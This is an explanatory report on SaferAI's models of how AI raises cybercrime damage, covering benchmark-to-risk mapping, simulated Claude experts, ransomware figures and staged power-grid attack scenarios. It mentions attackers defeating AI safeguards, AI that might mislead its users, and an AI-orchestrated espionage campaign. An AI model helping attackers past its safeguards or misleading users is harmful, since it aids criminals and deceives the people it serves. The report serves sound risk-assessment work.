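The report gives values for the same factors at the state-of-the-art AI level of October 2025 and at a saturated level, where AI solves every task in the two benchmarks. The values come from simulated experts. Multiplying the most likely values at each level gives totals comparable with the $104 million baseline.

| | Baseline | State-of-the-art level | Saturated level |
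|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Technical success rate | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Total damage | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

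The total rises about 2.5-fold at the state-of-the-art level, mainly because the success rate is higher, especially in execution, initial access and privilege escalation. It rises about 5.7-fold at the saturated level, where the number of attempts and the success rate each more than double. Damage per attack changes much less, because the simulated experts thought that payment depends mostly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance.

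A small part of the increase comes from curve fitting, not AI. The researchers did not ask for new estimates of the four tactics that already succeed at least 85% of the time, but the fitted curves for these tactics peak at slightly different values from the original baseline. This raises the combined success rate by about 5% at the state-of-the-art level and 6% at the saturated level.

The report's own most likely totals are much lower, at $103 million for the state-of-the-art level and $196 million for the saturated level. The $103 million isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made almost no difference. The baseline is the product of the factors' most likely values, while the $103 million is the most common result among the simulation's 100,000 draws. These can differ widely when many uncertain factors are multiplied.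 For the technical success rate at the state-of-the-art level, multiplying the most likely values gives 11%, but the most common simulated result is only 1.6%.

The simulated totals also vary widely, from $9 million to $1.7 billion (5th to 95th percentile) at the state-of-the-art level and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at the saturated level. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but much of the overlap comes from uncertainty that affects both levels, such as the number of gangs. The uplift is therefore less uncertain than the dollar totals, although it depends heavily on who supplies the estimates. Human experts who worked on this scenario expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did.

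## How benchmark scores and expert estimates enter SaferAI's models

The ransomware model's values for attackers who use AI depend on a benchmark score, which describes how capable their AI is, and on expert estimates of what attackers could do with an AI of that capability. SaferAI first tried combining the two in early 2025, on one step of one attack.

### A pilot study of a single step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, described a criminal group that breaks into a large American company with tailored phishing emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. They asked experts only about developing and deploying the malware, because that step depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks test. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that, without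 AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

The pilot measured AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the AI has to find hidden text by analysing or breaking into software. Cybench also records the fastest human team's time on each task. The researchers chose five tasks related to malware, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest task their AI could solve.

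The researchers invited 20 specialists, and nine attended a two-hour online workshop, split into two groups. The specialists had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. Two people left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people.

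Averaging the final answers that the researchers published gives these results:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that the leading models of late 2024 reliably solved most Cybench tasks that took people up to about half an hour, but few harder ones. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

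The 40–65% range understates the disagreement between the two groups, whose averages were 38% and 72%. With every other factor in the risk equation unchanged, the number of successful attacks would rise by half under group B's estimate and nearly triple under group A's.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve complex problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition tasks were too tidy to be a good guide, because real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few people know how to get good work out of an AI system.

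The discussions may have widened this gap, because experts could talk only within their own group and the answers within each group moved closer together. The final estimates of group B's two remaining members matched on each of the last three tasks. One of them wrote that, after the discussion, they were thinking less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. In group A, an expert raised one estimate from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. Agreement within a group is therefore weaker evidence than the same answers from people who had never spoken.

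Discussion can also correct mistakes. One expert estimated a 75% chance of success for an AI that could solve only the seven-minute task, then lowered it to 30%.

Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimates with each task because they saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty. But a task can take longer without being more relevant to an attack. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the second and third tasks because the third seemed more tedious than creative.

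According to the pilot study, building more competition-style tests would not resolve the disagreement. It recommended measuring attack steps more directly, for instance with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The nine full models still rely on benchmarks. In the December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues explain that uplift studies are expensive, can't test AI that doesn't exist yet, and can't realistically reproduce some attacks, such as one by a top intelligence agency on a weapons contractor.

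### Choosing Cybench and BountyBench

For the full models, SaferAI considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. It wanted realistic tests that other researchers trusted and current AI could not yet complete, with a fixed scoring system and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. Most did not qualify because they used multiple-choice questions, which are unlike real attacks, or relied on an AI system to grade answers.

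SaferAI kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find a flaw, exploit it or fix it. SaferAI used only the flaw-finding tests, which it considered the hardest and most relevant. The report describes BountyBench as having 40 flaws, but the report's difficulty ranking contains 47 tasks.

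The researchers generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws or working in real companies' systems.

### Ranking the tasks

The models represent an AI's capability by the hardest benchmark task it can solve and assume that it can also solve every easier one. Experts then consider only a few capability levels rather than every combination of solved and unsolved tasks. This works only if the tasks can be sensibly ordered by difficulty.

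Cybench tasks already have a difficulty measure, based on the fastest human team's solving time. The measure is imperfect because some tasks take a long time but aren't difficult, and the fastest team may be unusually good at that kind of problem.

BountyBench has no equivalent, and the size of the reward for a flaw was a poor guide to difficulty. SaferAI therefore used AI to rank the tasks in four ways: giving each task a difficulty score, estimating how long a person would need, repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and repeatedly picking the hardest. It combined the four lists with a Borda count, which adds up each task's positions and here ranks tasks with lower totals as easier. A cybersecurity expert separately ranked some of the tasks as a check.

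### From a test result to a level of AI

Real AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result SaferAI had came from OpenAI's o3 model, which found five of the 40 flaws (12.5%). In SaferAI's ranking, these were tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

To convert this result into a single level, the researchers added up the five positions, which gives 113. They then added up positions from the easiest task onward, stopping before the sum exceeded 113. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120. The researchers therefore modeled o3 as an AI that can solve the 14 easiest tasks.

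o3 had solved only two of those 14. The rule gives an AI credit for solving hard tasks by assuming it can also solve easy ones that it failed. An AI that solved only task 47 would count as able to solve the nine easiest tasks. The experts are therefore judging an imaginary AI with different skills from the one that took the test, though the rule may be a reasonable measure of overall ability.

SaferAI used a simpler method for Cybench. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, or about 20. SaferAI cautiously assumed that the model would have failed the five tasks it did not attempt, which lowered its score to 48% of all 42. It treated the model as able to solve the 20 easiest tasks. The same method would have put o3 at the fifth BountyBench task instead of the fourteenth.

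Asking experts about every task would have taken too long, so the researchers selected ten tasks from each benchmark for the simulated experts and five of those ten for the human experts. They then rounded the AI's level down to the nearest selected task.

| Benchmark | Level from test results | Task used with simulated experts | Task used with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 20th of 42 | 19th (43 minutes) | 11th (11 minutes) |
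| BountyBench | 14th of 47 | 14th | Listed as both 13th and 16th |

The report's worked example ranks the last task 13th, but its list of selected tasks ranks it 16th. The difference matters because the rule never rounds up. If 16th is correct, the rule should have chosen the third-ranked task, the only easier one that the human experts considered. The human estimates for the state-of-the-art level would then be for an AI that is too capable on BountyBench. On Cybench, rounding down makes the AI too weak, since the human experts' estimates are for one that can solve only 11-minute tasks. The human and simulated experts were therefore not judging exactly the same AI at the state-of-the-art level.

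### Nine people with 50 estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its main study, and nine took part. They estimated the effects of AI only for the model of ransomware against a smaller company. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI, and give a range and a written explanation for each. They first worked alone, then discussed the results in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then revised their estimates. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

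The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Some of this difference arises because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If two experts agree that AI would improve a step that already succeeds 60% of the time, their estimates can't be more than 40 percentage points apart, but their estimates of the number of new gangs can differ by any amount.

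The workshop discussion gives a better idea of what they disagreed about:

| Factor | Reasons to expect a large increase | Reasons to expect a small increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Newcomers could use old ransomware code that is freely available | Joining an established operation takes money and reputation, and LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per gang | AI could automate the slowest technical work | Gangs may not want the attention that more attacks would bring |
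| Spreading through the network | AI could do hours of human work by trial and error | Trial and error may alert defenders, and skilled attackers may not need the help |
| Victims who pay | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Company policy often determines whether a victim pays, and professional negotiators may outperform AI |

Several of these arguments have little to do with hacking skill. An AI could solve every task in both benchmarks without helping a newcomer gain a ransomware operator's trust. Many experts also found it hard to judge from the benchmarks whether more victims would pay. They noted that earlier AI models tended to improve at everything together, so a model better at coding was probably better at negotiating too. But newer training methods can make a model much better at technical work without improving its writing nearly as much.

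Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts knew when to be uncertain. An expert whose answer is far from the group's average has reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. The researchers measured the correlation between an answer's distance from the average and the width of its range, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. The simulation uses each expert's range as given, so an overconfident expert adds too little uncertainty to the result.

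A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI.

### Using Claude to simulate five experts

The nine models need thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could collect from people, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. The researchers described five specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude answer as each one. They prompted it to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard each step was, consider what this implied for the attack, and give an estimate with a range. They used only one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve the answers. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

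Only the ransomware model for smaller companies has estimates from both people and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

The model multiplies its estimates together, so even small differences compound. If the estimates for five tactics are each 6% lower, the combined probability of success is 27% lower. If the estimates for the number of gangs, attempts per gang and damage per attack are each 70% lower, the total is 97% lower. These are extreme cases, but they help explain why the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large.

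A minority of very high simulated outcomes raised the human average above the middle half of the outcomes, so the higher average does not mean that most of the people expected such a large increase.

The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. SaferAI acknowledges that its descriptions of the five simulated experts may have been too similar. All five also used the same underlying model, so they probably shared many of the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five specialists who learned the subject separately.

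The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though the prompt stated that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks. They may have been responding to how closely each task resembled the attack step, or SaferAI may have ranked some tasks incorrectly. The human experts' estimates of total risk did not fall as the AI became more capable, but these experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

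### Do simulated experts give accurate answers?

SaferAI published a separate technical report on its tests of simulated experts. According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated answers in those earlier experiments also resembled those of more cautious human experts. The researchers therefore think the simulated results may underestimate the total risk. But nobody knows the true values, so comparing the simulated answers with human ones can't show which are more accurate.

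*Scalable Delphi*, a later paper (2026), compared the estimates of simulated expert panels with known results on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.95, so the panels' estimates generally rose and fell with the real results. Mario Fritz, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the SaferAI report.

The high correlation is encouraging, but it does not show that the estimates are the right size. If a panel's answers were always half the true value, the correlation would still be 1. The test also covered only benchmark results, which are much closer to what an AI might know from its training data than the number of criminals who would take up ransomware. It therefore supports the simulated experts' judgement of technical difficulty more than their estimates of criminal behaviour, which differed most from people's.

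*Scalable Delphi* also argues that simulated experts are practical because they are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates and update them as threats change. Other researchers can repeat the process with different prompts or models, which would be very difficult with a panel of busy specialists.

### The weak link between benchmarks and attacks

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving attackers money, information or access. Two of the nine scenarios begin with phishing, but their risk models still use scores for solving hacking puzzles and finding software flaws. The simulated experts predicted a large effect on amateur phishing partly because existing AI could write personalised emails, which they must have learned from general knowledge about AI rather than from the benchmarks. If a new AI model wrote much more persuasive emails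 but was no better at hacking, its benchmark scores would not change, so the estimated risk would not change either.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, even for technical steps, no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an increase in any risk factor. They add in the methodology paper that the models are hard to check because there is little data on real harm that researchers can directly link to AI. An expert's estimate that an AI at a certain level would raise a gang's chance of success from 50% to 70% is an educated guess.

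SaferAI defends its use of explicit numbers by arguing that they expose disagreements, and the pilot is an example. If its two groups had said only that AI would give criminals "meaningful" help, they might have appeared to agree. Instead, their estimates differed widely, and their explanations showed that this was because they disagreed about whether competition tasks resemble real malware development. Researchers could investigate that question, but until it is resolved, SaferAI still has to choose an estimate for the model.

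In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of its work, a reader named Fabien suggested an alternative to SaferAI's models: show experts everything known about an AI and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could account for effects that the models leave out, such as a surge in attacks if crime becomes more profitable, or better defences if losses rise.

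Krys, a co-author of the SaferAI report, replied that experts had found narrower questions easier to answer. He also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, although he was not sure the estimates would still be better once the parts were recombined. He argued that experts answering a broad question may appear to disagree about the risk because they are imagining different attacks.

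Fabien answered that if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps. A model that imposes one way of combining them hides this uncertainty. This is a strong objection to treating agreement on the steps as evidence that the total is right. Asking the same experts about both the steps and the total would be a useful test. SaferAI hopes to do this, but had not yet done so because of the time and cost.

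### Attackers with unrestricted access

SaferAI's full models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which they could get by defeating its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. The pilot also assumed unrestricted access and treated the chance of getting it separately. Experts estimated only the chance of success with access.

In practice, access may vary between attackers. A determined gang might get around a leading AI model's safeguards, while an amateur might give up or use a weaker model with fewer restrictions. SaferAI's risk models also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Their results therefore estimate the damage that could occur if attackers widely adopted a given AI, not the damage they already cause with it.

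As safeguards improve, the assumption of unrestricted access will become less realistic, and SaferAI says modeling access separately will then matter more.

### How the inputs have aged

The state-of-the-art level dates from October 2025, and AI had already been improving quickly on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Earlier results | Score used for the state-of-the-art level |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024, about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
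| BountyBench | 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | 12.5% for o3 |

The two scores in the last column belong to different AI models. The BountyBench score was out of date from the start because the benchmark's public results did not yet include newer models, so SaferAI thought it had probably underestimated the best AI available even in October 2025. However, o3 had three attempts at each task, whereas SaferAI's risk models are supposed to use tasks that an AI can solve consistently.

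By October 2026, "state of the art" therefore described AI that was at least a year old. The models are fairly simple to update because the experts estimated the effects of several levels of AI in advance. Someone with new benchmark results can select a higher level without asking the experts again.

The estimates can also become outdated. The experts imagined how a more capable AI would help criminals, and they might answer differently after seeing one in use. GovAI's 2025 survey has the same limitation because it took place before the release of Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model. Attackers and defenders also change their methods, so an AI with the same benchmark score could be more or less useful to criminals a year later.

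A benchmark stops being informative once AI can solve all its tasks. SaferAI chose benchmarks that AI could not yet complete, but its models cannot distinguish an AI that barely solves the hardest selected tasks from one that is far more capable. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of Google DeepMind's original hard challenges. In his comments on SaferAI's work, Fabien doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

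Krys agreed that relying on two benchmarks was "probably the main limitation" of SaferAI's approach. He said the group was working on adding several kinds of evidence:

- **Cyber ranges:** simulated computer networks in which an AI has to carry out several stages of an attack.
- **Transcript analysis:** studying records of what an AI did during a test, not just whether it succeeded.
- **Incident trackers:** collections of reports about real events, including attacks that involved AI.

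Cyber ranges could address group B's main objection in the pilot, because they require the AI to connect many steps instead of solving separate puzzles. If a range recorded how far the AI got, modellers could compare its progress with individual tactics, such as gaining higher permissions or moving to another machine. But unless the simulated network had realistic defenders, success would not show whether the AI could avoid detection. Incident reports would provide evidence from real attacks, although victims often keep attacks secret and may not know whether the attackers used AI.

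Adding benchmarks also makes the experts' job harder. With one benchmark and five levels of AI capability, an expert gives five estimates for each factor. Two benchmarks create 25 combinations of levels, and three create 125. For the ten factors in the ransomware model, going from one benchmark to three would raise the total from 50 estimates to 1,250. SaferAI suggests asking only about the most informative combinations, or using several test results to estimate a smaller number of underlying skills. With the second approach, experts would judge how each skill affects an attack, but the modellers would have to decide which skills matter and how well each test measures them.

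## What SaferAI's models found, including the power-grid attacks

Murray and colleagues found that expected annual damage at the state-of-the-art level (the best benchmark results of October 2025) was above the baseline in seven of their nine scenarios and below it in two. Damage rose further at the saturated level. Neither amateurs nor states consistently benefited more from AI.

### Results by scenario

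The table compares the state-of-the-art level with the baseline, except where it mentions the saturated level. All the estimates with AI come from simulated experts.

| Scenario | Expected annual damage | Chance of success | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur phishing | Up, by the largest ratio | Up | One of the two largest increases in the number of attacks |
| 2. Data breach | Up | No improvement | One of the two largest increases in the number of attacks |
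| 3. Access broker | Up | Up | A fall in some estimates, outweighed by increases in others |
| 4. Denial of service | Up | Up | A fall in some estimates, outweighed by increases in others |
| 5. Ransomware, smaller company | Up | Up | More attackers |
| 6. Ransomware, large company | Down | Up | Little change in the number of attackers |
| 7. Small infrastructure | Up | Up | A larger increase in successful attacks than in scenario 8 |
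| 8. Large infrastructure | Up | Up | More attackers relative to scenario 7, especially at the saturated level |
| 9. State espionage | Down | Down | A fall in all four factors of the risk equation |

The researchers measured each change as a ratio, dividing average damage with AI by average damage at baseline. Amateur phishing had the highest ratio, but AI may add more damage through other attacks, because the added damage also depends on the size of the baseline. For example, if amateur phishing cost $10 million a year and AI made it five times as costly, the added damage would be $40 million. If power cuts cost $1 billion a year and AI raised that by 20%, the added damage would be $200 million.

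In the phishing scenario, the simulated experts thought AI could already help amateurs both research their targets and write to them. In the data-breach scenario, AI did not make an attack more likely to succeed, so the extra damage had to come from other factors, such as the larger number of attacks.

### The dollar estimates and the human experts

Murray and colleagues published dollar totals for AI-assisted ransomware attacks on smaller companies, split into ransoms and recovery costs. They presented the other scenarios' results as charts. The table gives the most common simulated result, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

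| | State-of-the-art level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | $20 million ($1.3 million to $374 million) | $37 million ($4.2 million to $673 million) |
| Recovery | $77 million ($6 million to $1.4 billion) | $155 million ($22 million to $2.3 billion) |
| Total | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The ransom and recovery figures don't sum exactly to the total because each of the three is the most common value in its own distribution, and such values don't generally add up.

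If the totals follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits the product of many uncertain quantities, the published ranges imply average damage of about $450 million at the state-of-the-art level and $780 million at the saturated level. The baseline average is about $245 million, so AI multiplies the average damage by about 1.8 at the state-of-the-art level and 3.2 at the saturated level.

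The nine human experts expected much larger increases at both levels, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the increase at the saturated level were ten times as large, average damage would be about $5.6 billion a year. Ransoms make up about a fifth of the damage in this model, so one narrow type of gang would collect around $1.1 billion a year. Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms from all attacks worldwide in 2024. Some of the human estimates were therefore extreme, though they could still be right, since an AI that solves every benchmark task might greatly expand the criminal market.

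However, the human experts' uncertainty followed a more sensible pattern than the simulated experts'. The human experts gave more weight to very high outcomes as the AI became more capable, as one would expect when people imagine systems they have never seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty was similar at all three levels and lowest for the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts' estimates may therefore leave out some of the worst outcomes at the saturated level.

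### Why damage fell in two scenarios

In one model, AI reduces the harm from state espionage. The simulated experts expected "operational friction", meaning that current AI might mislead its users or slow them down. Because the model multiplies its estimates, several small reductions can lower the total a lot. The experts had a similar concern about AI's effect on the size of ransoms from large companies.

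The width of the simulated experts' ranges also lowered the averages. The curve fitted earlier to the baseline number of ransomware gangs runs from 0 to 70, peaks at 10 and has an average of about 18. Suppose a simulated expert estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of only 5 to 20. By the PERT formula, the new average is

**(5 + 4 × 11 + 20) / 6 = 11.5**

The average falls by 37% even though the expert expected an increase. Murray and colleagues found that in these scenarios the simulated experts often gave ranges that were much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, even though the prompts included them.

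The researchers did not measure how much of each fall came from friction and how much from narrower ranges. Friction is a weak explanation for a lasting fall in espionage, because a top intelligence unit can stop using a tool that slows it down. The simulated experts' answers included the point that such a unit could probably limit the friction. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign as evidence that AI can give attackers meaningful help.

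In the large-company scenario, the chance of success rose, so the fall must come from the other factors. Friction in ransom negotiations is again a poor reason to expect less damage, because a gang could negotiate without AI. Some attackers might trust a bad tool for too long, but both falls are probably mostly artefacts. They are better read as showing little or no measured uplift than as evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

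Narrower ranges can also exaggerate uplift. If we use the same formula for simplicity, a tactic with a most likely success rate of 90% and a range of 40% to 100% has an average of about 83%. Narrowing the range to 80% to 100% raises the average to 90%, even though the most likely value stays the same. The same change in nine tactics would double the attack's overall chance of success. This can happen because researchers set the baseline ranges from past data, whereas Claude supplied most of the ranges for AI-assisted attacks. The comparison would be fairer if the simulated experts estimated the baseline too.

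This problem also affects the comparison between smaller and larger ransomware victims. In the models, AI clearly increases the number of attackers and successful attacks against smaller companies. Against large companies, the number of attackers barely grows and successful attacks increase only modestly. Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI does not help gangs move up to richer victims. But the ranges in the smaller-company model stayed wide, at 1 to 40 gangs at baseline and about 4 to 58 at the state-of-the-art level. If the ranges narrowed only in the large-company model, some of the difference comes from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

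### Two attacks on electricity companies

In Scenarios 7 and 8, a leading state hacking unit (OC4) prepares to cut off electricity during a future crisis. Murray and colleagues based the targets on real types of American electricity companies.

| | Small infrastructure | Large infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Regional distributor | Company serving several states |
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7–9 million |
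| Power lines | 25,000 km | Over 230,000 km |
| Annual revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Defences | Meets regulations on paper but is vulnerable in practice | Stronger, but uneven across the company |
| Power cut | Tens of thousands of customers in several counties | About 1 million customers in three grid regions |
| Duration | Several hours to several days | Not specified in the scenario summary |
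| Damage | Local economic losses, with effects on hospitals, telecoms and factories | Billions of dollars in direct losses |

The attack has the same main stages in both scenarios:

1. **Initial access:** the attackers enter the company's office network through a flaw in its remote-access equipment that defenders do not know about.
2. **Privilege escalation:** they gain administrator permissions.
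3. **Lateral movement:** they cross from the office network into the separate systems that control the flow of electricity.
4. **Impact:** they open circuit breakers, the switches that cut the current, in many places at once.

The larger attack requires more preparation between the third and fourth stages. The attackers study over 1,000 substations, copy data on their layout and settings, and choose about 30 that carry a lot of power. They also have to work through several connected office networks, each with its own administrators. A successful attack on the larger target does more damage but takes more work and better coordination.

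The researchers built these attack scenarios from separate incidents, including a 2017 campaign against Western energy companies and the 2022 use of sabotage malware in Ukraine. Each stage therefore has some precedent, but the incidents don't show how often one team could complete the whole sequence against an American company.

In the large-company model, the simulated experts consistently thought that the AI of October 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. They expected an AI that solved every BountyBench task to be able to exploit real systems, which would make the attack more likely to succeed. Solving every task is a plausible threshold for the first stage, but it is a weaker basis for predicting success inside the control systems, because BountyBench tests flaws in ordinary software such as web applications, not in equipment that runs a power grid.

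As AI improved, the number of attackers rose more for the large company than for the small one, especially between the state-of-the-art and saturated levels. Murray and colleagues saw this as possible evidence that AI lets attackers take on larger targets. But the number of successful attacks rose less for the large company. If the rise was smaller relative to the baseline, more states would try to attack large companies, but AI would do less to help them succeed or make more attempts. If it was smaller only in absolute terms, the large company may have had fewer successful attacks to begin with. The result is too ambiguous to show whether AI makes larger targets easier to attack.

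The attackers' plan to wait for a crisis also complicates the risk equation. AI could help a state gain hidden access to ten times as many companies without making a crisis any more likely. The equation has no separate factor for the probability that the attackers use their access, so estimators have to include it in one of the four existing factors. Otherwise, the model will count damage from access that the attackers never use.

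### How these attacks compare with a national blackout

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines a much larger attack that causes $100 billion in damage. It estimates that causing that much damage would require cutting power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

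Those figures imply a cost of about $140 per person per day. At that rate, and with 2.5 people per customer, SaferAI's million-customer power cut would cost about $350 million a day. It would have to last nearly six days to cause $2 billion in damage, so the "billions" in SaferAI's scenario depend heavily on attackers keeping the power off after they open the breakers. The rate may not apply to a smaller blackout.

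GovAI considered attacks that physically damage grid equipment and attacks that start and sustain a cascading blackout, in which one failure leads to others. It found no single technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint was the operational capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The simulated experts focused on exploits instead. Part of the difference is that an attack on one company requires much less coordination than an attack on the national grid. Multiplying the damage in a model of the smaller attack is therefore not enough to predict the larger one.

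GovAI argues that fear of retaliation or escalation strongly discourages even capable states from attacking on this scale outside an active conflict, so making such attacks easier for them has an unclear effect on risk. The attackers in SaferAI's models likewise limit the damage to avoid provoking a full response. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier and may be more useful for deciding when AI developers need safeguards. SaferAI's large-company scenario is much closer to that size.

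### Dividing the increase among the factors

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to identify what drives the increase in damage. This method from game theory divides a joint result among its contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

The dollar increase attributed to each change in a model depends on the order in which the changes are applied. In the smaller-company ransomware model, AI at the saturated level raises the most likely number of gangs from 10 to 17.7. This adds about $80 million to the $104 million baseline if applied first, but about $257 million if applied after all the other changes, because each new gang then makes more attempts, succeeds more often and does more damage.

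In both cases, however, the extra gangs multiply the total by 1.77. The researchers therefore used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's Shapley value becomes

**log(value with AI / baseline value)**

and no longer depends on the order. They then divided each value by the sum of all the absolute values, so that the shares add up to 100%.

Applying this to the most likely values in the smaller-company model gives the following shares. The researchers' percentages differ because their analysis uses averages.

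| Factor | Ratio at state-of-the-art level | Share | Ratio at saturated level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1.20 | 20% | 1.77 | 33% |
| Attempts per gang | 1.08 | 8% | 1.25 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 1.71 | 59% | 2.20 | 46% |
| Damage per success | 1.12 | 13% | 1.16 | 9% |

No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios. A factor that drove most of the increase in one model could be negligible in another, or even have a negative share because it fell. The only consistent result was that attempts per attacker never had the largest share. According to the simulated experts, attackers who made many more attempts would risk attracting the police and would need more infrastructure.

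The shares do not measure the size of the uplift. If only one factor changes, its share is 100% whether it rises by 2% or tenfold. A defender needs both the share and the total increase to decide which factor matters.

Murray and colleagues also found that all four factors contribute to the uncertainty in total damage to a similar degree, so better data on just one, such as the number of gangs, would leave much of the uncertainty.

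### Which tactics gained the most

The researchers applied the same method to the tactics in each attack. Five had the most influence on the chance of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. Their report's summary lists only initial access, execution and impact.

At the state-of-the-art level, initial access was one of the largest contributors in many of the models but had a negative share in some. The narrower ranges may again be the reason.

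The ranking also partly reflects the researchers' decision not to re-estimate tactics that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In the smaller-company ransomware model, that left only the five tactics that gained the most overall. A tactic gets a share of zero in any scenario that does not include it, so tactics that appear in many scenarios have more chances to rank highly.

These rules make the ranking less useful for judging where AI is most capable. An AI that excelled at finding and copying valuable data would barely affect the results for smaller companies, because the model assumes gangs already do this well.

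In that model, execution accounts for 41% of the gain from the five tactics at the state-of-the-art level, based on the most likely values. Initial access becomes the largest contributor at the saturated level, with 33%. Execution's high share depends on its very uncertain 50% baseline.

### Why the results do not add up to a world total

Murray and colleagues do not provide a world total for AI's effect on cybercrime, though someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want one. They had to define each scenario narrowly to make the estimates more accurate, so the nine models leave out most attacks. They cite estimates of worldwide cybercrime damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ransomware against smaller companies, at $102 million a year, would be no more than about 0.1% of that.

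Nor can anyone scale the nine results up to cover the rest, because the researchers favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to help with.

Even adding up just the nine scenarios could count some gangs and losses twice, because attackers can switch between scenarios and the broker model already includes some ransomware damage. A worldwide estimate would need many more scenarios and a way to divide attackers and losses among them.

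### What the estimates leave out

The models hold defences constant as AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for a small business with few security staff, but even modest improvements in defence could greatly reduce the damage. In the smaller-company ransomware model, the most likely values give total damage of $258 million at the state-of-the-art level. If better defences reduced the chance of success by 10% at each of the five tactics, the total would fall to about $152 million, which would remove more than two-thirds of the increase over the baseline.

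The estimates may also miss extreme losses, because it is hard to judge how often disasters happen and how bad they could be. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million, but one in a thousand costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, and an expert who considered only ordinary cases would estimate only about half that. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may care more about the chance that damage exceeds a certain amount than about the average. Halstead and Righetti model one source of extreme losses, destructive worms.

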